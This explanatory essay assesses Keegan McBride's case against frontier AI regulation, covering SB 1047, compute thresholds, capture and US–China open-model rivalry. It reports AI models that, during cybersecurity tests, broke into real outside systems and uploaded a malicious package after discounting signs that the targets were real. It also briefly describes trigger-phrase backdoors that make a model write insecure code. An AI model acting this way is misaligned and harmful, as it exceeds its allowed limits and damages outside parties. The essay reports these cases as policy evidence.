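# Keegan McBride's case against restrictive frontier AI regulation

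## Who is Keegan McBride, and which AI rules are in dispute?

Keegan McBride is a researcher from Washington State who studies how new technologies change states, governments and the balance of power between countries. Since 2023 he has argued in essays, interviews and policy papers that safety rules that hold back advanced AI, especially AI that anyone can download, would do more harm than good to the United States and its allies. This is part of a wider dispute over frontier AI regulation, meaning laws aimed at the most capable general-purpose systems. The dispute began in earnest in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. By December 2026, one bill had been vetoed in California and a disclosure law was in force there, while several competing bills had been introduced in Congress.

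McBride took a master's degree and a doctorate at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin. He then lectured in AI, government and policy at the Oxford Internet Institute. His research there covered public-sector digitalisation, global digital infrastructure and competition between the United States and China, according to *Dr. Keegan McBride*, his profile at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He is an adjunct fellow at CNAS, a Washington think tank, and its profile still lists the Oxford post, which he has since left. *Tech Geopolitics* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's notice for a talk he was to give that June, describes him as Director for Science and Technology Policy at the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation. He also holds fellowships at the Hertie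 School and the Foundation for American Innovation.

His main texts on AI policy are short, and most of them appeared in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security:

- July 2023: *Regulation is Not Enough*, in Just Security, on the contest between democracies and authoritarian states over AI.
- 29 September 2023: McBride's *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful*, a comment on the Bletchley Park summit.
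- 6 June 2024: *Open Source AI*, in Just Security, on open models and Western security.
- November 2024: *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, in Just Security, on Chinese use of an American open model.
- 19 April 2025: *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, which CNAS also posted, a co-written article for Real Clear Defense.
- 2025: *Shaping the World's AI Future*, in Just Security, on American and Chinese digital strategies.
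- 21 August 2025: *Scaling Laws*, a podcast with Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, on the state of open models.
- January 2026: the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper with four co-authors on how far countries can control their own AI.

### Frontier, open-weight and closed models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be unremarkable the next. This is awkward for legislators, who need a criterion they can measure, ideally before the model exists. Most have settled on the amount of computation used in training.

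Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service. McBride's November 2024 essay lists Meta's Llama, France's Mistral and the Emirati Falcon as open, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as closed. After release, the developer of a closed model can still watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

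McBride usually calls open-weight models "open source AI", as does his employer, the Tony Blair Institute, in *Open Source* (2026). Stricter definitions of open source also require the training code and information about the training data, which many developers of open-weight models do not release. A model can be open or closed whether or not it is at the frontier, so a rule for frontier models can affect open-weight models even if it never mentions them.

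### Four kinds of rule

Arguments about "AI regulation" often run together rules that ask quite different things of a developer.

Under a licensing regime, a developer must have government permission before training or releasing certain models. The developer applies and supplies evidence, and the regulator can refuse, attach conditions or later withdraw the licence. Most countries regulate medicines this way, so a company may not sell a new drug until the regulator approves it.

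A compute threshold determines when a developer's legal duties apply, and those duties can be heavy or light. The developer estimates how many arithmetic operations a training run will use, and if the total exceeds the threshold, the duties apply regardless of what the model can do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations and required companies above it to report their training plans and safety-test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10^25, above which the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Neither the order nor the Act makes the developer wait for approval.

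Disclosure duties require a developer to tell the public or the government how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what the tests found, or whether an accident has happened. These disclosures are usually due when the model is released, at fixed intervals afterwards, or within days of an incident. A developer that has published its report can release the model the same day.

Export controls limit the sending of goods, software or technical data to foreign countries or persons. A company may be free to build and sell a product at home but still need the Commerce Department's permission to ship it abroad. That permission is called an export licence, which is easy to confuse with licensing in the first sense. The two are most alike for open-weight models, because putting weights on the internet sends them to every country at once. McBride wrote in a November 2024 essay that the ENFORCE Act,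 an export-control bill then before Congress, "could effectively prohibit" American developers from releasing such models. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, but it has since used export controls on models itself, in a June 2026 action that took two Anthropic models offline. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* recounts that action.

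### SB 1047

The best-known attempt to regulate frontier models in the United States was SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. McBride does not mention it in his four essays from 2023 and 2024, but it is still the most useful example because it combined a compute threshold with several kinds of duties and because many people mistook it for a licensing bill.

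In its final form, the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. Once computing cost less than one dollar per 10^18 operations, the dollar threshold would determine which models were covered, because a developer could exceed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which analysed an earlier version, treated the $100 million figure as the practical limit on who had to comply.

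A second trigger covered fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it. Otherwise, the modified model counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer's duty of care extended to it. This matters most for open-weight models, because people the original developer doesn't know fine-tune them.

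The duties came in stages. Before training began, the developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and tampering;
- build in the ability to shut it down promptly and completely;
- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's Attorney General.

The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so it did not require anyone to shut down copies that other people had already downloaded.

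The bill required the developer to test before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and to take reasonable care to prevent one. The main examples were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill also covered harm on a similar scale from a model acting with little human oversight. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer would also have to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

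Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, and could ask a judge for an injunction. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, which would be $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

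These requirements did not amount to licensing. The developer wrote the protocol, ran the tests and decided whether the remaining risk was reasonable, and no official had to approve the model before training or release. The closest the bill came to licensing was its ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, but the state would have had to go to court to enforce it. The bill also created a Board of Frontier Models to update the definition of a covered model and set auditing rules and guidance, but the board had no power to grant or refuse permission.

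Amendments softened SB 1047 before the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentary on the near-final bill, thezvi attributes many of the last amendments to Anthropic. Those amendments dropped a proposed new state agency and the threat of perjury charges for false statements, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care.

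Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, which thezvi reproduces in full in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he objected mainly to how the bill chose its targets. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

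### From the 2023 licensing proposals to the bills of 2026

OpenAI helped bring licensing into the American debate a year before SB 1047. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That July, Markus Anderljung and other researchers, including OpenAI staff, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and offered licensing as one way to make developers comply. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for an AI law centred on a licensing body.

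Congress passed no such law. Biden asked for reports in his October 2023 order, and California also moved towards disclosure after the veto. Newsom convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to draft a framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The Senate first passed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, by 37 votes to none. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

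SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the dollar test for training costs, the shutdown duty, the compulsory outside audits and the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it comes out. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

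Federal policy in 2026 is less clear. An executive order in June ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Six months later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described approval before release as in effect the Trump administration's current approach. It also reported that the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If this is right, the government now practises something close to licensing, though no statute provides for it.

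Congress has been slower. A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte and Scott Franklin, also a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. That version relied on published risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own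 AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

At the start of December three frontier AI bills led the field, none of them yet law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it run evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would also leave stronger state laws in place, a reversal of the June draft. They differ in what happens when the government does nothing:

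| Proposal | Main sponsor | Must a developer wait for approval? | Other main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Yes, before releasing an advanced model | A full licensing regime |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No, but the government could block a model | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | No general approval requirement, but the government could block a model | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

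Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could go ahead unless the regulator stepped in, while under the MONITOR Act it would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Altman proposed this approval rule in 2023, but SB 1047 never contained it.

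## Why does McBride doubt the case for special rules on frontier models?

McBride's doubts predate all of these bills. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, McBride (2023) flatly rejected the idea that AI would end the world in *AI, Geopolitics, Regulation, and Digital Innovation*. He expected AI to make existing systems more efficient, so people and governments who already do bad things could do more of them. He also disputed the common claim that AI was unregulated, because laws against stealing intellectual property, causing deaths or discriminating apply whatever tool the offender uses. He therefore wanted existing regulators to get more skills and powers. He wrote that creating new agencies to monitor, inspect or regulate AI "does not make sense", least of all a global one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

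If AI only amplifies what people already do, and existing law covers those actions, a law aimed at frontier models would add little. Most of McBride's later scepticism about safety rules is consistent with this reasoning.

### The argument against the Bletchley summit

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where it hoped governments would agree on the risks of the most capable models. About a month beforehand, McBride predicted that it would fail. His argument went roughly as follows:

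1. The organisers worried mainly about existential risk, the risk that AI brings civilisation to an end. McBride granted that new models "can empower bad actors", but he wrote that the idea of AI ending the world in the near future "is not grounded in reality".
2. A small group of organisations and individuals had shaped the summit around that worry. He linked the worry to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI risk. He thought its views had strong support from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his advisers, and that this made others doubt Britain's ability to lead on global rules.
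3. Global rules were unlikely anyway. States wanted AI for their own strategic advantage, relations between the United States and China were poor, and existing forums such as the Global Partnership on AI had achieved little. Only a few companies and states could build frontier models, most of them American or Chinese, so Britain had little leverage.
4. The White House already had voluntary commitments from the leading companies on the same risks, including internal and external security testing before release. McBride asked what the summit could add.

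He gave no argument for the first claim, but it matters less than it might seem, because someone can think extinction very unlikely and still want rules against an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people. SB 1047 targeted harms on that scale, and McBride's concession about bad actors applies to many of them.

The third claim has better support. But if only a handful of developers can build these models, it also follows, though McBride did not draw this conclusion, that a law aimed at them affects very few firms and a regulator can keep track of them all.

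A paper McBride later wrote with five others takes a different position on the fourth point. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) warns that companies often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. It says that making the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding is a step in the right direction. Ritchie makes the same case more bluntly in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026), complaining that Britain has "stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models".

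When the summit ended, McBride said it had failed. In *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, a collection of reactions from University of Oxford academics, he argued that two rival efforts, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and Biden's executive order, had undercut it. He expected the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had signed, to have little effect. Robert Trager, a specialist in AI governance, disagreed in the same collection, citing the new safety institutes, a scientific report that Yoshua Bengio was to lead, and China's presence.

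Three years on, I'd score this as a split decision if forced to, but the two halves are of different kinds.

McBride was right that the Bletchley summit would not lead to binding global rules on frontier models. But 16 companies signed safety commitments at the next summit, in Seoul, and Britain's AI Security Institute was still testing frontier models in 2026. By then, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which McBride thought had overshadowed the Bletchley summit.

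### McBride on SB 1047, licensing and thresholds

McBride does not seem to have taken a direct position on SB 1047, licensing or compute thresholds in any essay he wrote alone. His 2023 remark about new agencies would count against a licensing body, though he was not discussing licences. In June 2024, while the California legislature was considering SB 1047, he complained in Just Security that safety concerns were leading Western policymakers to propose limits on open AI, but he named no bill.

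On a Just Security podcast about the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025, McBride criticised the idea that a few trusted companies could keep AI locked down. He said that such talk "has a chilling effect on innovation" even when no policy follows, and that some companies had avoided certain partners because they expected new regulations. He did not name the companies, so it's hard to know how common this was.

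McBride discusses SB 1047 only in the 2024 joint paper, which is friendlier to the bill than his essays might suggest. He and his five co-authors described the $100 million cost threshold as a way to target the most powerful models "without burdening startups and academics". They called compute thresholds an "imperfect proxy for risk". They thought the limited risks of current models did not justify a restrictive approach, yet they supported binding risk-management and reporting duties for well-resourced developers.

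According to an editor's note, co-authorship does not imply agreement with every point, so none of this establishes what McBride himself thought of the bill. The press release for the paper, *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* (Margetts, McBride and Mökander, 2024), is closer to McBride's 2023 position. The three stressed the danger of regulating "too much, too soon" and preferred strengthening existing regulators to creating a new one for AI as a whole. In the paper itself, the six authors left open whether a new frontier regulator might be created later.

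### Regulatory capture by firms

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. Critics of frontier rules usually mean a version in which large firms welcome regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals more.

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, auditors and a testing team however many customers it has. Suppose these cost $5 million a year. That is an extra 0.1% for a company that spends $5 billion a year on its models, but an extra 25% for one that spends $20 million. Some small companies will give up, leaving the large one with fewer competitors.

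Felipe Thomaz, a marketing scholar, made this argument in the same University of Oxford collection as McBride's assessment of the summit. He described the summit and Biden's order as the result of a successful year of lobbying by the largest AI companies, which feared "homebrewed competitors". He also thought governments would now require approval before public testing and release, but Biden's order required only reports. The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* similarly argues that SB 1047 would make it nearly impossible for smaller companies to compete.

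OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which fits poorly with the theory that the bill would have benefited the biggest companies. OpenAI argued that the bill's focus on national security risks made it a matter for the federal government, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Among the large developers, Anthropic came closest to supporting it, telling Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

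The cost mechanism also applies poorly to this bill, because the hypothetical company spending $20 million would have been far below the bill's cost threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what the large developers already claimed to do.

A better version of the objection is that the bill would hurt small companies indirectly. Many of them build on open-weight models that a large developer gives away. If legal risk led Meta to stop releasing its models, those companies would lose the models they build on, even though the bill placed no duties on them. Senator Wiener answered that the bill protected open development through its $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and its limits on developers' duties for copies outside their control. Those provisions address small companies' duties, but they don't guarantee that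 large developers will keep releasing models.

OpenAI has also changed its position, publishing its own blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint came a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. In July, Swanson (2026) warned in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* that a partnership between government and "Big AI" in the name of safety was the ultimate threat.

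A company's support for regulation is weak evidence of capture, because the company might support a rule that is cheap for it, hurts its rivals or is sensible. Who has to comply and who decides are more informative. On that test, the capture objection is much stronger against licensing than against SB 1047, because a licensing official has to decide whether each model may go ahead, and a large company can spend years cultivating that official. Capture can also produce weak rules. Wei and colleagues worry that it will get in the way of safety and fairness, and Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, likewise treat industry interference, with governments' complicity, as the problem.

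### Capture by an ideological network

McBride's 2023 essay points to a different kind of capture, in which the people shaping policy want to prevent a catastrophe and have no product to protect. In this kind of capture, a small network funds research, supplies advisers and drafts proposals until officials treat its priorities as natural.

Opponents of SB 1047 made the same charge more harshly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, co-sponsored the bill. From the New World's polemic *Block SB 1047* calls the centre "an extremist organization" and argues that its beliefs produced a bill designed to harm AI research itself.

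The network influenced both the summit and the bill, which is a fair reason to check whether officials heard from anyone else. But its influence gives little reason to think it is wrong about the risks, because that depends on what the models can do. By 2024, support for some binding duties also extended well beyond the network. Contributors to McBride's joint paper included staff from Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI, as well as Anthropic and the Centre for the Governance of AI, though they did not necessarily endorse every point.

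### Is compute a good measure of danger?

A compute threshold is only useful if the models above it are more dangerous than the models below it. Heritage's commentary rejects that premise and proposes rules on how people use a model. McBride's joint paper makes a more moderate objection, that training costs may fall and that someone could build a small model specifically to have harmful capabilities.

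Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher who appeared on the 2025 podcast with McBride, explained that as AI development becomes more efficient, developers can reach a given capability with less compute and get more capability from the same compute. The first effect makes a fixed compute threshold less effective over time, because models below it can reach capabilities that once required crossing it.

It's possible to estimate how fast. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose a developer trains a model with C operations, where C is above 10^26. If h is the halving time in months, another developer can match that model with 10^26 operations after

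t = h × log2(C / 10^26) months.

For a model that used 5 × 10^26 operations, log2(5) is about 2.3, so the wait is 2.3 × 8, or roughly 19 months.

| Compute used for the original model | Wait with 8-month halving | Wait with 5- to 14-month halving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 8 months | 5 to 14 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 19 months | 12 to 33 months |
| 10^27 | 27 months | 17 to 47 months |

So if one developer had trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations at the start of 2025, another could have matched it by about August 2026 with a model just under the threshold, without being subject to any of the duties.

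These numbers are rough. The underlying data run from 2012 to 2023 and measure how well models predict text, which differs from how well they help with a cyberattack. The estimate also leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Heim pointed out that newer reasoning models gain a lot from computation they use while answering, which a training threshold does not count. If anything, these gains make the real wait shorter than the estimate.

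Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. Heim himself, with Leonie Koessler, argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should serve as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. Compute is easy to measure, even in advance, and correlates with a broad range of capabilities. Tests of the model can then determine what else the developer has to do. In their Lawfare essay *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Anderljung and Korinek call for oversight, reporting and risk management for the most advanced systems, and a compute filter can help a regulator decide which systems to examine first.

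The delay in the table also somewhat supports the defenders of special rules. A new capability will usually appear first in a very large model above the threshold. If its developer has to test it and report the results, governments get perhaps a year or two of warning before smaller developers can reproduce it.

Updating the threshold is difficult. To keep covering models of the same capability, a legislature or regulator would have to cut it tenfold about every 27 months, on the central estimate. After two cuts, the threshold would be 10^24 operations, and the law would apply to many of the small companies and universities it originally spared, bringing back the fixed-cost problem. Raising the threshold to follow the frontier avoids this but leaves increasingly capable models outside the law. McBride and his co-authors favoured combining several measures, such as compute and cost, and leaving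 the numbers to expert bodies. That allows faster updates, but someone still has to choose between covering small developers and missing dangerous models.

### The evidence of 2026

In 2023 it was reasonable to say that nobody had seen a frontier model do serious damage outside a laboratory. The events of 2026 make some parts of McBride's position harder to defend and other parts easier.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings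 were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no evidence that they had tried to hide what they were doing. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These incidents were far too small to refute McBride's claim about near-term extinction, but they weaken the picture behind it, in which AI makes bad actors more efficient. The testers were not bad actors and did not intend to attack anyone outside the test. Human error made the attacks possible, and the models carried them out despite signs that the targets were real. This is a mild form of the "loss of control" that McBride thought took up too much of the Bletchley agenda.

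The break-ins also weaken his appeal to voluntary commitments. The companies had promised to test models before release, and those tests caused the break-ins. A licence required only for release would also have come too late. Rules on how developers run tests, or a duty to report incidents quickly, look more relevant.

The second body of evidence concerns deliberate misuse. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the agency did not consider them novel, and good security practice would have prevented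 nearly all of them.

This is very close to what McBride predicted in June 2023, when he wrote that AI would help people do bad things more efficiently. But it makes the concession about bad actors more damaging to his argument. Writing in Just Security in November 2024, he described open models as "a real tradeoff between control, security, and innovation", and the security risks now include actual attacks.

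This evidence supports frontier rules less than it may appear to. Cheap open models may well fall below a 10^26 threshold, in which case a law like SB 1047 would not have covered them, and attackers who bought resold access did not need open weights. The agency's own remedy, better security practice, is also something existing regulators can demand without a new frontier law. The break-ins and attacks are little evidence of whether governments can agree, so they do not weaken McBride's claim that rivalry between states prevents global rules.

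## Would restrictions on American AI help China?

McBride's best-known argument starts from the rivalry between the United States and China, which also made him doubt the Bletchley summit. If the two countries won't agree on common rules, a limit on American AI binds only the United States. He made this case in two essays, in June and November 2024. He wrote the second with Dean W. Ball, according to Ball's author page at Just Security. Ball later advised the White House on AI policy and now works for OpenAI.

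Taken together, the essays argue roughly as follows:

1. Much of the world will build its AI systems on open models.
2. Whoever supplies those models gains influence over other countries' digital infrastructure, and security advantages with it.
3. China will supply open models whatever the West does.
4. So limits on Western open models would hand the market to China without holding back Chinese AI.

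Developers will probably build heavily on open models, mainly because training a leading model is so expensive that most researchers and companies are better off adapting one that someone else has paid for. McBride and Ball argued in Just Security that sharing models openly also speeds up innovation and improves security, and that many countries have no other way to take part in AI.

In his June essay for Just Security, McBride wrote that Western governments had pushed China into open source by restricting its access to advanced chips, keeping Huawei and ZTE out of their markets and resisting Chinese undersea cables. He argued that open source puts China in a better position to shape the world's digital infrastructure. But he does not object to every control. On the DeepSeek podcast in February 2025, he complained that the chip controls had been slow and leaky, and said he expected Washington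 to enforce them properly.

### The Llama case

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes the year before. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the case showed that the ENFORCE Act, the export-control bill, was needed to "keep American AI out of China's hands".

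McBride and Ball replied within a week that the model was Llama 1, from early 2023, which they called ancient by AI standards. They argued that China already had models that matched or beat American ones, and that closing a model would not keep it from China, because a rival can train a new model on the closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. They pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen sometimes identified itself as Claude.

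This reply is convincing for Llama 1, since an army that can use Qwen loses very little without Llama 1. But the reply is weaker for more capable American models. If an American developer published a model well ahead of anything in China, the Chinese military could download it the same day, and the model would be new and hard to replace. The NTIA, a federal agency whose report McBride and Ball cite for the benefits of openness, also warned that rival countries could use American models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, "perhaps substantially".

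Later evidence supports the point about copying, within limits. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July 2026 the White House accused one of them, Moonshot AI, of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation contributed relatively little to K3, if anything. Distillation also takes more work than downloading an open model, because the copier has to get past account checks, pay for the queries and train a model. The developer may also notice and cut off access. Closing a model therefore slows copying, which has some value when the American lead is only a few months.

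### How much of the world builds on open models?

The best public measurements come from Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026). They tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and assigned each to the region where its developer is headquartered.

| Developer's region | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 | Share of the year's growth |
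|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 62% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 32% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 6% |

Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By February 2026, they were also the base for 70% of new derivatives, or modified versions. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to many models, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months.

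Downloads are a poor measure of use. A test script that fetches the same file every night adds a download each night, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for a year adds only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, make up about three quarters of total downloads. The figures classify developers, not users, so they don't show how many of the downloads happen outside China. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026), which otherwise makes much the same case as McBride, gives a lower Chinese share of 41% over the past year and warns that downloads alone do not translate into products or revenue.

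Evidence from research papers points the same way. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among scientific papers relying on a single model family, 22% used Qwen, about half of all those that chose open-weight models. Chinese models together made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of the single-family papers and OpenAI's open model in 0.7%. The Qwen figures imply that about 44% of these papers used open-weight models, so closed models still have the larger share even among researchers, who have more reason than most people to want the weights.

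Governments build on open models too. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Some of these projects build on Llama, Mistral or Qwen, though other governments are training models from scratch. Ukraine chose Gemma for its national language model, according to a Tony Blair Institute paper. McBride was right about demand for open models, at least for research, start-ups and national projects.

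### Does supplying the model bring influence?

This is harder to establish, and the essays mostly assert it. One route is commercial. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which then attract more users. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, with China giving the weights away, selling the technology around them and gaining from the dependence.

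Lennart Heim raised the main difficulty on the Just Security podcast. He doubted that models were "sticky", because researchers and companies would quickly switch if Meta released something better than DeepSeek. He worried more about data centres, phone networks and chips, which a country can't replace as quickly.

Lambert and Brand's figures support Heim. Europe's share of new derivatives, nearly all of it due to the French company Mistral, fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. If leadership in open models gave a country lasting influence, Mistral and Meta should have kept more of their share. This lowers the stakes of McBride's argument, since neither gaining nor losing the lead need be lasting. China won the market in a year, and the United States could win it back if it is still allowed to compete.

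McBride's claim that Chinese models would embed "techno-authoritarian" values is weaker still. Open weights are easy to modify, and McBride and Ball themselves wrote that attackers can strip out a model's safety features. Users can remove censorship in much the same way. Heim added that DeepSeek's censorship operated mostly in its online service, not in the model. A hidden backdoor is a more serious worry. Heim described research in which a model wrote sound code until a trigger phrase appeared, then wrote code with security holes. Such a trigger is very hard to find, and a Chinese model inside critical infrastructure would give Beijing an opportunity that a model's popularity alone would not.

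### Will China keep supplying them?

On the podcast, Heim asked whether the Communist Party would keep letting Chinese companies publish their best models. McBride thought it would. He said China had committed to open source from chips to operating systems, and he couldn't see it surviving with closed AI.

He was right for the next year and a half. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. Lambert called it the strongest open model ever and put the gap to the best American models at perhaps three to five months. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that same month that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones.

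McBride's other forecast from the podcast did badly. He said Chinese developers would "absolutely" struggle to bring their models to the world as export controls tightened. In the same conversation, he warned that the rest of the world might end up running on Chinese AI, and that warning has proved more accurate. A shortage of chips does make it hard to serve customers, and Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. But a company that publishes its weights doesn't have to serve every user itself, because others can download the model and supply the chips to run it.

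Beijing's intentions have since become less clear. Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi Jinping's July speech praising open source also called for "security and controllability". He concludes that the government could stop open releases if it wanted to, but has not decided how to balance openness with control. Officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

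Draft export controls followed on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The rules would exempt technology already in the public domain and simplify licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies had to start registering certain transfers at once. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-linked account and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

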